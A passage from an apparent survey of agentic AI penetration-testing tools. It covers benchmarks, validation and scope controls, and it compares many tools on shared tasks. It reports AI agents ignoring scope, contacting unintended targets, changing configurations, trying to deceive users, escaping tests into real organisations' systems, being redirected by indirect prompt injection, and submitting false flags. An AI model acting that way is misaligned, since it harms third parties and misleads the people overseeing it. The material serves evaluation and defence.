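On a practice target, the agent can prove success by recovering the flag, but this check is reliable only if something outside the agent compares its answer with the real flag. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, 8 of the 13 specialised tools reported a false flag at least once, sometimes because the agent mistook an encoded string for the flag. A tool that accepts a false flag may also stop before finding the actual weakness.

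Real systems have no flags, so the next best evidence is a proof of concept (PoC), a saved demonstration that somebody else can repeat. Strix uses PoCs as its main filter, and its developers promise "Real validation with PoCs, not false positives". Strix first looks for possible flaws, and then its agents try to demonstrate them. In an example from freeCodeCamp's *How to Use Strix, the Open-Source AI Agent for Security Testing*, Strix runs the application in a sandbox, triggers a harmless action and saves both the demonstration and its output.

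A good demonstration also needs a control. If a tool reports that an attack exposes a private page, it should check that an ordinary visitor can't open that page. Otherwise it may report a public page as a leak. The check should start from a new session, because a login left over from an earlier step could explain the result.

Some tools use a separate agent to validate findings. The University of Nebraska at Omaha's *Strix Review* describes one agent that tests for a type of flaw and another that checks the results. The second agent may catch careless mistakes, but two agents with the same backbone model can share a misunderstanding, as can a panel of judge models. Repeating the recorded steps with ordinary software is more reliable when the expected result is clear.

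Validation can filter out real flaws as well as false ones. Suppose an agent suspects 50 flaws, of which 10 are real. If validation confirms 9 of the real ones and 2 of the others, 82% of the 11 reported findings are correct, compared with 20% before, but one real flaw is missing. Validation will also miss flaws that nobody can safely demonstrate, such as one that would crash the server. A careful tool would list these separately as unconfirmed.

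A person still has to decide what some findings mean. Software can show that a sales assistant can open every customer's order, but the shop may have intended this. Human review takes time, so services such as Cobalt's reserve it for the software's findings. Review matters more when the tool can act on its own findings. Strix can run whenever a developer proposes a code change, and a vulnerability it reports can stop a release, so a false finding could delay a safe update.

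### Scope limits

The owner's permission for a penetration test covers only certain systems and actions. An online shop, for instance, can authorise tests of its own website but not of its payment processor's systems. An agent might reach those systems by following a link.

Strix lets the user put the scope, exclusions and rules of engagement in an instruction file, but a model can still break these rules. *The rise and rise of LLM-powered PenTesting systems* (Al-Sinani, Mitchell and Al-Hosni) reports that agents may ignore constraints, contact unintended targets, change a system's configuration or try to deceive its users. Text on the target may also redirect the agent through indirect prompt injection.

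Limits set outside the model are therefore more dependable. A firewall can block connections to any address not on the agreed list. The tester can give the agent accounts with few privileges, cap the number of actions and keep a log that the agent cannot edit. These measures also have gaps. For example, if two businesses share a server, permitting its address may let the agent reach both.

Al-Sinani and colleagues recommend that people approve the agent's actions, enforce the scope and make decisions with serious consequences. Approving several hundred routine actions would use up much of the time saved, so it probably makes sense to require approval only for actions that could change data, interrupt a service or reach a new system.

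These limits became a practical concern in 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of security tests and into the systems of real organisations. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents and concluded that the field's agents can act but do not yet have bounded authority or auditable behaviour. Their review covers research systems, so some commercial products may have better controls.

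### One engagement in outline

Suppose the shop's team builds a practice copy of its website with two invented customers, Ana and Ben. The team hides a flag in the delivery notes of one of Ben's orders. It gives the agent Ana's login and keeps Ben's for checking the result. If the agent had both logins, it could open Ben's order legitimately, so finding the flag would not show that it had exploited a flaw.

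Before the run, a person sets the scope: one website, no deletions, no contact with the payment company and at most 200 actions. A firewall enforces the address, and the scaffold counts the actions. The run might then go like this:

| Stage | What the agent observes | Decision | What the tool stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | The site has a search box, an account page and an order page | Try the search box first | A list of pages and a plan with three branches |
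| First attempt | Ten test inputs produce ordinary search results | Drop this branch | The inputs and a note that they failed |
| Scope check | The order page links to the payment company | Leave the link alone | The address, marked as out of scope |
| New lead | Each of Ana's orders has its own number | Test whether the site checks who owns an order | Ana's order numbers and the suspected flaw |
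| Test | Ana's session can open an order that isn't hers | Treat this as a possible finding | The request, the reply and the flag |
| Validation | A new session as Ana gets the same result, and a visitor without a login gets a refusal | Send the finding for review | Steps to repeat both checks |
| Review | The reply contains Ben's address | A person confirms the flaw and sets its severity | The confirmed finding and the reviewer's reasons |

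The design choices affect several of these steps. A strictly linear tool might have finished reconnaissance before it found the order numbers, and then had no way to go back. A poor summary of the failed searches might have dropped the order page from the plan. An agent without a limit on attempts could have used all 200 actions on the search box.

For the review, a team member logs in as Ben and confirms that the order belongs to him. The team also compares the flag with the original, which it kept on a machine the agent couldn't reach. The match proves that the agent read the delivery notes, and the log shows that it did so from Ana's session.

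After the developers fix the flaw, the tool can repeat the saved steps. The application should now refuse Ana's request for Ben's order but still let her open her own. If the tool tests only the refusal, it might mistake a broken order page for a successful fix.

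## Which parts of a penetration test the tools can do

The shop's agent found a flaw in the order page, but the run produced no information about the office network, the company's cloud accounts or the source code, because the team never pointed the agent at them. For an agentic penetration-testing tool, coverage runs along three lines:

- Type of target: a web application, an internal network, a cloud account or source code.
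- Stage of the engagement: anything from reconnaissance to the final report.
- Degree of autonomy: how much of this the tool does without a person.

A vendor can truthfully claim full coverage on one of the three dimensions while offering very little on the other two. For example, a tool might handle every stage of a web test but be useless on an internal network, or scan all four types of target but leave every attack to a person.

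The published evidence is also uneven. Many tests cover web applications, and several cover internal networks. For source code, He and colleagues list CyberGym, with 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, and CyberGym-E2E, in which agents must find, demonstrate and fix flaws. There is much less evidence on cloud accounts. Deng and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that their tests leave out cloud-specific attacks.

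### Levels of autonomy

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation to security tools. A tool's place on his six-level scale depends on which of four jobs it can do by itself: planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating.

| Level | What the tool does by itself | His example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No tools | Nothing | None, since even a terminal is a tool |
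| 1: Manual | None of the four jobs, because a person makes every decision | Metasploit |
| 2: LLM-assisted | Planning | The original PentestGPT |
| 3: Semi-automated | Planning, scanning and exploiting | AutoPT, VulnBot |
| 4: Cybersecurity AI | All four, with some human oversight | CAI |
| 5: Autonomous | All four, in all conditions | None yet |

The scale separates an adviser like PentestGPT from a tool that carries out its own attacks, but it has no level for an agent that works alone on a single stage. Suppose the shop buys an agent that takes a suspected flaw, writes a demonstration, runs it and corrects its own errors without supervision. The agent can exploit a flaw but can't plan a test or scan for flaws. Rating it Level 3 would overstate how much of the test it covers, and rating it Level 1 would omit that it needs no supervision.

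The scale has a similar problem at the top. A tool that carried out an entire penetration test unaided would stay at Level 3 unless it also mitigated the flaws it found, although the client normally fixes them. Mayoral-Vilches's table defines mitigation as applying countermeasures, but his description of CAI refers to suggesting them. He leads the work on CAI, which is the only example at Level 4, and he calls it semi-autonomous in practice.

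A buyer would learn more from a separate entry for each stage. For the shop's single-stage agent, the entries would be "unsupervised" for exploitation and "done by a person" for every other stage.

### What each type of benchmark can show

Researchers use five main types of benchmark, and a good score on each supports a different conclusion.

| Type | Example | What a good score supports | What it leaves open |
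|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | XBOW's 104 web challenges | The tool can exploit a planted flaw | Whether it can search a large system, or recognise a secure one |
| Single host | PentestGPT's 13 practice machines | It can get from a first scan to full control of one machine | Whether it can move on to other machines |
| Multi-host network | GOAD, a practice network of five Windows hosts | It can reuse stolen logins and move between machines | Whether it can do so while defenders respond |
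| Known CVEs | CVE-Bench, with 40 flaws in web applications | It can exploit a flaw that somebody has already documented | Whether it can discover a new one |
| Single stage | PentestEval | It can do that step when the earlier steps went well | Whether it can complete a whole test |

Deng and colleagues point out that a capture-the-flag challenge always has a solution, whereas a real system may have no exploitable flaw. An agent that never gives up and reports anything suspicious could therefore do very well on challenges but give a real client far too many false alarms.

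The types overlap. AutoPenBench, for instance, has 22 artificial tasks and 11 based on real CVEs. A score may be low because the model is old or the budget is small, or high partly because of contamination.

### Good steps and failed tests

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7, on each stage of a penetration test to find where they fail. Three experts independently attacked each of 12 vulnerable web systems, which were built for the study and based on real incidents. Their merged answers became the reference for 346 tasks. The models started each stage from the experts' answer to the previous one, so an early mistake could not lower a later score.

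| Stage | Average score | What the score measures | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering possible weaknesses | 0.29 | Overlap with the experts' list | Researching the framework and overlooking the application built on it |
| Filtering the list | 0.55 | Overlap with the experts' selection | Misreading ranges of version numbers |
| Choosing the next attack | 0.25 | Agreement with the experts' priorities | Ignoring that one attack depends on another |
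| Writing the exploit | 0.26 | Share of exploits that worked | Leaving out required parameters |
| Repairing the exploit | About 0.6 | Share of broken exploits that then ran | – |

Overlap here means the number of weaknesses on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. If the experts and the model each list ten weaknesses and share five, the overlap is 5 / 15, or 0.33.

Two of these results are worse than they look. A repaired exploit counted as a success if it ran without errors, but while 69% of the first attempts ran, only 26% achieved their purpose. In choosing the next attack, the average model did only as well as a simple ranking by standard severity scores.

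Yang and colleagues also connected the stages into a pipeline, with GPT-4o as the backbone model, and ran it three times on each system. It succeeded in 11 of 36 runs (31%). This rate can't be estimated by multiplying the stage scores, because most of them aren't probabilities of passing a stage. Multiplying GPT-4o's scores for the first four stages gives 0.39 × 0.65 × 0.27 × 0.27, or less than 2%, far below the observed rate. An attacker needs only one route in, and a list that matches the experts' poorly may still contain it.

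Replacing the model's work with the experts' answers shows more directly where the pipeline fails. The success rate rose to 50% with the experts' list of weaknesses, 53% when they also did the filtering, and 67% when they chose the attacks as well. The exact figures are doubtful, because Yang and colleagues report that the last version succeeded every time on seven systems and at least once on the other five, which implies at least 26 successes in 36 runs, or 72%. The other two rates are also too low for the counts reported with them. Success still clearly rose as the experts' answers replaced more of the model's work, and the remaining failures suggest that writing a working exploit was a problem even with a perfect plan.

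Existing tools did no better overall. PentestGPT succeeded in 39% of runs when human experts carried out its advice and 31% when software replaced them, a difference of only three runs. VulnBot and PentestAgent, which needed no human help, succeeded in 6% and 3%. Both did worse than Nuclei, a conventional scanner that uses fixed templates and no language model, which succeeded in 11%.

An "end-to-end" run in this study began with a ready-made profile of the target, compiled by ordinary scanning programs, and ended once the attacker had achieved the planned break-in. The runs did not test whether a tool could do its own reconnaissance, move through an internal network or write a useful report.

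### Longer attacks

Deng and colleagues' February 2026 study helps explain why success on web challenges doesn't carry over to networks. Of their 200 failed runs, 42% were caused by missing programs, faulty commands or misread output, and the other 58% by poor memory or planning. Better tools resolved 68% of failures on web challenges, which typically take one to three steps, but only 21% on GOAD, where an attack takes five to ten.

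They also tested PentestGPT v2 by adding its parts one at a time. With GPT-5.2 as the underlying model, better tools raised the score on the web challenges from 54% to 68% but made no difference on GOAD, where the agent still took over two of the five hosts. Adding better planning and memory raised that to four. A vendor could therefore improve a product's web score considerably without making it better at attacking a network.

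At best, the complete system succeeded on 91% of the web challenges, 12 of the 13 practice machines and four of the five GOAD hosts. The web figure is the best of three trials, which averaged 89%. On GOAD, the agent failed to capture the main domain controller, the server with authority over the rest of the network. A client would probably care about that machine more than the other four.

These are the developers' results for their own system, mostly on machines with published solutions. A live contest in 2025 on Hack The Box, a training platform, was a better test. Deng and colleagues report that their agent solved all eight of the easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones and neither of the two in the top category, "Insane". They think it fails when an attack requires something new. On one practice machine, the agent had to attack a custom protocol with no public documentation.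 Its difficulty estimates could not distinguish an unfamiliar problem from a hopeless one, and it gave up after three attempts.

### A live network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested agents on a real university computer science network of about 8,000 hosts. They paid ten professionals 2,000 US dollars each to test the same network for up to ten hours. They also ran six existing agents and their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to any number of sub-agents and a separate module checks the findings. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours in each of two configurations, but only the first ten hours counted.

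Each finding earned points for technical complexity and for severity, with severity points ranging from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. Testers earned fewer complexity points for only confirming a flaw than for exploiting it. The table shows the top four and some of the others.

| Place | Participant | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
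| 2 | ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 of 13 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

The second place doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. ARTEMIS with mixed models would also come second on severity alone, and third on complexity or on the number of valid findings. But it still missed most of the known vulnerabilities. The professionals together found 49 different ones, and ARTEMIS found at least one that they all missed, so its nine valid findings are at most 18% of the known total, compared with 26% for the best professional.

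ARTEMIS's success depended partly on the type of interface. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page, but ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical interface and reported only minor configuration flaws there. It also mistook failed logins for successful ones, because the server returned a success code before sending the visitor back to the login page. Working with text helped ARTEMIS on an older server whose page modern browsers would not load. The professionals gave up on that server, but ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

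Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed. It found three with the most detailed hints, but only one when told just which host to examine. They conclude that recognising a promising flaw was harder for the agent than exploiting it, which fits PentestEval's low scores for gathering weaknesses and choosing attacks. ARTEMIS also tended to submit a finding and move on, whereas the best professionals used a flaw to get further into the network. The trial is therefore better evidence about finding ways in than about post-exploitation.

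In their summary, Lin and colleagues compare ARTEMIS, at 18 dollars an hour, with a professional at 60, but the 18 dollars is for the configuration that came seventh. The one that came second cost 59 dollars an hour, almost as much as the professional. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agents throughout and could stop them at any time.

The trial also shows how uncertain the autonomy labels are. Lin and colleagues excluded CAI because they considered it semi-autonomous, although it is at Level 4 on Mayoral-Vilches's scale. Claude Code and another agent, MAPTA, refused the task and so completed none of the stages, whatever their technical ability. ARTEMIS ran on the same models without a refusal.

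The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is also short for a job that usually takes one or two weeks, and each configuration of ARTEMIS ran only once. The trial shows that an agent nobody tried to stop could compete with professionals on a real network in 2025.

### XBOW on the leaderboard

In June 2025 XBOW's system reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report security flaws. Mayoral-Vilches quotes XBOW's claim that the system "requires no human input", but notes that XBOW's security team reviewed the 1,060 findings before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. XBOW had also built automatic validators, such as one that opens a page in a browser to check whether an attack runs. Mayoral-Vilches works on a rival system, but XBOW itself acknowledges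 the human review.

The result is good evidence that the system, together with its reviewers, could find many real flaws in other companies' software. Nobody knows how many flaws the system missed, so the result doesn't give a detection rate. It also isn't an equal comparison between XBOW and human hackers, because participants choose their own targets and hours. Suppose a person finds nine of the ten flaws in each of five applications, while a tool finds one of the ten in each of 500. The tool has 500 findings to the person's 45, so it would probably rank higher on a leaderboard based on accepted reports, but the person would still be the better choice for a company that wants a thorough test of one application.

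### Limits that have moved

Older articles often cite two low scores as the limits of these tools. In the original tests, the best agent exploited 13% of the flaws in CVE-Bench, and an agent working alone completed 21% of AutoPenBench. Both scores are out of date. xOffense, a system whose developers trained an open model on penetration-testing data, scored 72.72% on AutoPenBench, according to He and colleagues. They don't say what the percentage measures, but it matches 24 of the benchmark's 33 tasks, and the earlier 21% matches seven. Lin and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that leading models scored around 50% or below on CVE-Bench and two other benchmarks. That is too vague to replace the 13% figure, but it is a good reason not to quote 13% as a current limit.

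*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), reports a faster change. In the researchers' earlier experiment, people with up to eight hours and help from August 2025 chatbots almost never solved the harder capture-the-flag challenges. In 2026 the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than 20 dollars in total. A person gave simple instructions and stepped in only when a process hung.

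The later experiment used newer models and replaced a chatbot that advised a person with an agent that runs its own commands, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had left on a target, which saved time and money. At least one run was therefore easier than it should have been.

The clearest evidence on networks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Taking over its simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", requires a chain of 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the set-up described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a fairly standard agent with ordinary security programs can use up to 100 million tokens per run, and nine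 milestones record partial progress.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation "The Last Ones", completing it in 3 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10. In a later round, AISI recorded 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos was also the first model to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* shows that older models such as GPT-4o stall early in "The Last Ones".

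With ten runs each, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, since the 95% confidence intervals run from about 7% to 65% and from 26% to 88%. The change from no completions to several matters much more. By May 2026, at least the strongest models with very large budgets could carry out a long attack on a network from start to finish, though earlier that year it was still reasonable to say that models could not. A commercial tool may use a weaker model or stop much sooner to save money, so its buyer can't assume the same result.

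The evidence for other limits comes from tests of older models. All of Yang and colleagues' end-to-end runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, even in the version of their paper accepted in October 2026. ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces when it ran on 2025 models. These weaknesses may have shrunk a great deal, but a buyer would need a new test to find out.

Active defence is the most important gap. In PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark, every agent scored zero on tasks where a web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests, protected the target, according to He and colleagues. Sperisen and colleagues expect agents to solve the existing simulations of passive, vulnerable systems soon, and they recommend tests in which human defenders can detect an attack and respond. Such tests cost more to build, and the results depend on how good the defenders are. Until they exist, a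 high score on a practice network is weak evidence that a tool could get past a security team trying to stop it.

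## What happened when penetration-testing tools were run on the same tasks

A developer who tests a new tool usually also chooses the model, the budget and the targets, so a high score could come from any of those choices. In April 2026, Peng and colleagues published an experiment that held the model and the targets constant. Thirteen open-source tools attacked the same 22 web applications with the same backbone model. Two general coding agents with a short prompt did the same, as a control to show how much the specialised designs add.

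### How XBOW built the benchmark

The 22 applications come from XBOW's set of 104 practice challenges. In Sequoia Capital's interview *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, de Moor says the company wanted a new set because its product had scored 75% on existing practice tasks and he suspected that the model was repeating answers from its training data.

XBOW therefore hired several penetration-testing firms to design new tasks, giving them only a list of vulnerability classes to cover (XBOW, 2024). Each task is a small web application in its own container, with a hidden flag. XBOW kept the tasks confidential until their release and added canary strings, which mark files that model developers should leave out of their training data. Before publication, XBOW could guarantee that no solution was on the web or in any model's training set, but it no longer can.

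XBOW's product solved 85% of the new tasks. According to a summary in *AI for Pentesting*, an online catalogue of tools, the company also gave the tasks to five professional testers and says its system matched in 28 minutes what a senior tester did in 40 hours. XBOW paid for the tasks, ran the product and announced the result, so this is weak evidence about the product. The tasks are more useful, because outside firms designed them and a flag is easy to check.

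In April 2026, 0sec (2026) found that 39 of the 104 tasks would not build on a clean machine, because software packages they download had moved or disappeared. Anyone who wants to run the full set now has to repair the broken ones first.

Peng and colleagues left out pure puzzles and chose nine easy, nine medium and four hard tasks. This selection is harder than the full set, which has 45 easy, 51 medium and 8 hard tasks according to *XBOW CTF Lab*, a page by the vendor RedPick. If both use the same difficulty labels, a tool that failed only the hard tasks would solve 92% of the full set but earn 69% of the points in the April experiment.

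### Fifteen systems with one model

All 15 systems used DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, including the baseline built on Anthropic's Claude Code. Each system attempted every task twice, and Peng and colleagues cleared its memory and reset the target before each attempt. An attempt counted as a success only if the system submitted the flag the researchers had planted. More than 15 people with a background in security spent four months reading the logs, 660 from the main comparison and over 800 from later tests.

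Most tools kept their own default step limits, so the experiment compares them roughly as a user would find them rather than with equal resources.

An easy flag earned 2 points, a medium flag 3 and a hard flag 5. The maximum for one run is therefore:

9 × 2 + 9 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 65

The published scores add up both runs, so the maximum is 130. The results confirm this, since the winner has 36 points for easy tasks, which is twice 18. Dividing the points for each level by the value of a flag gives the number of flags:

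| System | Easy flags (of 18) | Medium flags (of 18) | Hard flags (of 8) | Score (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 18 | 14 | 2 | 88 |
| LuaN1ao | 13 | 14 | 3 | 83 |
| XBow-Competition | 17 | 11 | 2 | 77 |
| SickHackShark | 14 | 13 | 2 | 77 |
| **Kimi CLI baseline** | 17 | 11 | 1 | 72 |
| **Claude Code baseline** | 14 | 12 | 1 | 69 |
| Tinyctfer | 17 | 8 | 2 | 68 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 14 | 9 | 0 | 55 |
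| newmapta | 15 | 8 | 0 | 54 |
| H-Pentest | 12 | 8 | 0 | 48 |
| Cruiser | 9 | 8 | 0 | 42 |
| CHYing | 11 | 6 | 0 | 40 |
| sub-agent | 9 | 3 | 1 | 32 |
| VulnBot | 9 | 3 | 0 | 27 |
| PentestGPT (adapted) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Some of the names are misleading. XBow-Competition comes from a group called M-SEC, not from XBOW. The PentestGPT in the table is another project's autonomous adaptation of the 2023 design, so its 18 points are not a score for the original, which advises a human tester, or for PentestGPT v2. Strix, PentAGI and CAI did not take part.

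Both baselines beat nine of the 13 specialised tools. Their scores differ by three points, the value of one medium flag, over 44 attempts each. The Kimi baseline's score is slightly uncertain because a separate table of running times lists 16 easy and 13 medium flags for it, which would make its score 76.

Luck could easily move a tool's score in the April experiment by six or seven points, and the gap between two tools by about nine. This estimate is based on *Baselines Before Architecture*, in which Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran a coding agent twice on all 104 tasks and 22 of them changed result between the runs. If an agent solves a task with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the number of flags it wins in those two runs. At the same rate, about 4.7 of the 22 tasks in the April experiment would change, so the standard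 deviation over two runs would be √4.7, or about 2.2 flags, and the average flag is worth three points.

These are rough figures from a different agent and model, but they suggest that the gaps between neighbouring tools in the top half of the table could be chance. CTFSOLVER's 16-point lead over the Kimi baseline may well be real, but two runs aren't enough to establish it. The baselines lead the weakest tools by about 40 to 50 points, which is much too large a gap to be chance.

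The weights also affect the ranking. LuaN1ao and XBow-Competition both won 30 flags, but LuaN1ao finished six points ahead because it won more of the high-value ones. The difficulty labels behind these weights are imperfect. Four tools solved the same hard task in both runs, while all 15 systems failed the same medium task.

### Why some designs did better

Peng and colleagues attribute CTFSOLVER's success to how it divides work. One agent explores the site and suggests possible weaknesses, then several identical agents pursue different suggestions at the same time. These agents hardly need to communicate, and when one succeeds, the rest stop. LuaN1ao's agents instead share a graph of tasks and another of findings, so each agent can use what the others discover.

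Many of the weaker tools had memory that did not work as intended. H-Pentest began summarising once its context reached 6,400 tokens, which threw away clues before the agent could use them. CHYing's code included a function for saving discoveries, but no agent had access to it. Tinyctfer's agent took plenty of notes but read them back only twice across all its logs. The last two tools would still appear on a feature list as having memory.

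Two of the specialised tools run on the same coding agents as the baselines, which allows a closer comparison. XBow-Competition, which uses Kimi CLI, scored five points more than the Kimi baseline, while Tinyctfer, which uses Claude Code, scored one point less than the Claude Code baseline. The logs from one task show how a specialised design could hinder the model. The baseline sent a test input directly and saw an error message that named the forbidden character. Tinyctfer required a Python script for each test and recorded only that the input had been blocked, so the model lacked the information it needed for its next attempt.

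The baselines had XBow-Competition's tools but not its knowledge base, and a prompt that told the model it was a security expert and that the test was legal. When the researchers removed XBow-Competition's knowledge base, the system became almost the same as the Kimi baseline, and the two scored 71 and 72.

### Changing one part at a time

The researchers removed the knowledge bases from six tools:

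| Tool | Score with the knowledge base | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 |
| LuaN1ao | 83 | 90 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 |
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that knowledge bases often do harm, because the retrieved text doesn't fit the target and misdirects the agent. A safer conclusion for most of these tools is that knowledge bases usually make little difference. The changes for LuaN1ao and CyberStrikeAI are no larger than chance could produce, and the agents seldom consulted their knowledge bases. Half of LuaN1ao's logs contain no completed lookup.

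Cruiser is the best evidence of harm. Its knowledge base included sample passwords, and the agent kept trying variations on them at the login page until it ran out of steps. Without the samples, it found the right login by itself. The size of the effect is doubtful even here, because Cruiser gained a net seven flags but completed a lookup in only nine of its logs.

Stored knowledge helped CTFSOLVER on a task that uses a version of the Apache web server with a published flaw, because its knowledge base contains a working exploit for that flaw. CTFSOLVER captured both flags with the knowledge base and neither without it. The four points it lost on this task equal its entire drop in score when the knowledge base was removed. Across all 15 systems, 25 of 30 attempts at this task identified the right CVE, but only 8 turned it into a working attack. A ready-made exploit was therefore much more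 useful than general advice about a type of vulnerability.

A larger set of tools made little difference. CyberStrikeAI scored 55 with 30 tools and 58 with 115, again a gap of one medium flag. On one task, the version with 115 tools never used the program designed for that kind of flaw.

The choice of backbone model mattered more. The researchers tried five models in two of the better tools:

| Backbone model | CTFSOLVER | XBow-Competition |
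|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner-v3.2 | 91 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 | 88 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 55 |

Opus ranked first and GPT-5.2 last with both tools, but the order of the other three models depended on the tool. Gemini also did better with the tool that did worse with the other models. CTFSOLVER's strict step limit partly explains this, since it cut Gemini off on some tasks when the model was close to a solution.

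GPT-5.2's low scores also depend on the tools, so a single penetration-testing score for the model would mean very little. XBow-Competition treats a turn without a command as the end of the test. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote a summary after about 20 of the 100 permitted rounds, which ended the test. It succeeded in 50% of the attempts in XBow-Competition, whereas Dhakal and colleagues measured 80% for the same model in OpenAI's Codex. Their full set of 104 tasks is easier, but that can't explain the whole difference, because the model succeeded in only 56% of the XBow-Competition attempts when the hard tasks were left out.

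### False flags

Agents sometimes submitted flags that did not exist. Peng and colleagues say in their introduction that eight of the 13 specialised tools did this at least once, but their results list only six: CHYing on nine tasks, H-Pentest on six, Tinyctfer on five, SickHackShark on four, CyberStrikeAI on three and sub-agent on one. These are 28 of the 286 tool-task combinations, or about 10%. The introduction may use a looser definition, such as one that counts tools that offered a "probable" flag after giving up.

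Most false flags came from the model misreading a string. One task's home page had a Base64 string that decoded to a joke about being a "script kiddie", slang for an amateur hacker, and several agents took it for the flag and stopped. On a task that required linking two flaws, SickHackShark linked them successfully using a test file that contained a made-up flag, then mistook that flag for the real one when the page displayed it. The attempt counted as a failure, although the agent had done the difficult part of the attack.

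Other false flags came from the software around the model. When a sub-agent's model wrote a placeholder for a flag in its notes, a pattern-matching rule accepted it as a real flag and ended the test. Developers can fix this kind of mistake, but the first kind is harder to remove and also happened with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

A false flag earned no points, so it could not directly inflate a tool's score, but in a client's test the same behavior would produce a false finding. The full benchmark doesn't show this problem either, because, as ZeroPath's *Towards Actual SAST Benchmarks* points out, it reports only the percentage of tasks solved. ZeroPath made its own version to count false positives.

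A check outside the agent can catch many of these mistakes. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) gives the example of an agent that claims it can inject commands into a database. The checking software asks the agent for two requests, one that should make the database wait for one second and one for five. The software then sends both requests itself and measures the delays. Because the agent can't fake these delays, the software can reject a finding that the agent invented.

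### Plain coding agents on the full benchmark

Dhakal and colleagues at Kroda Labs focused mainly on coding agents in their July 2026 study. They ran Codex, OpenCode and Pi on all 104 tasks. The agents kept their usual settings, had no special security instructions and worked on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with penetration-testing programs. Before each attempt, the researchers planted a new random flag so that a model could not succeed by remembering an old one. They first ran all three agents with GPT-5, then tried newer models in Codex.

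| Agent and model | First run | Second run | Solved at least once | Solved both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi, GPT-5 | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 84 | 82 | 92 | 74 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 96 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

When all three agents used GPT-5, Codex solved 12 or 13 more tasks in the first run than Pi and OpenCode did. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.023 against Pi and 0.015 against OpenCode). Codex also cost more than twice as much, about $28 a run compared with $12, because it kept trying for longer. OpenAI makes both Codex and GPT-5, so Codex may also suit the model better.

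Adding security instructions to the prompt did not help Codex. It solved 70 tasks in each run with its default prompt, 64 and 58 with a detailed security prompt, and 60 and 68 with another version. Both security prompts also cost more. If this applies to other models, the prompt in the April experiment may have slightly lowered its baselines' scores.

The study then compares Codex with the published results of two specialised systems. MAPTA, which has separate agents for coordination, attack and validation, solved 76.9% of the tasks with GPT-5, 9.6 percentage points more than Codex's average of 67.3%. PentestGPT v2's reported score with GPT-5.2 was 85.0%, 5.2 points above Codex's average of 79.8%.

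Dhakal and colleagues call this gap the architecture residual, meaning the part of the score beyond what a plain agent with a similar model achieves. If the published results varied between runs as much as Codex's did, each gap would have a standard deviation of about four points by chance alone. In that case, MAPTA's advantage is probably real, but PentestGPT v2's could easily be due to chance. However, the researchers did not run either system, and they had to repair about 40 tasks, so their targets differed slightly from those used for the published results.

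A weak baseline can make a design look better than it is. In Deng and colleagues' own tests, PentestGPT v2 started from a basic agent that solved 54% of the tasks with GPT-5.2, so the complete system appeared to add about 31 percentage points. Its gain over Codex with GPT-5.2 is about five points.

Codex solved 81 tasks at least once in its two GPT-5 runs, and MAPTA solved 80. This comparison favours Codex, which had two attempts at each task and cost about 55 dollars in total, while MAPTA cost 21. The single-run scores are a fairer comparison for a client, unless the client plans to run the agent twice.

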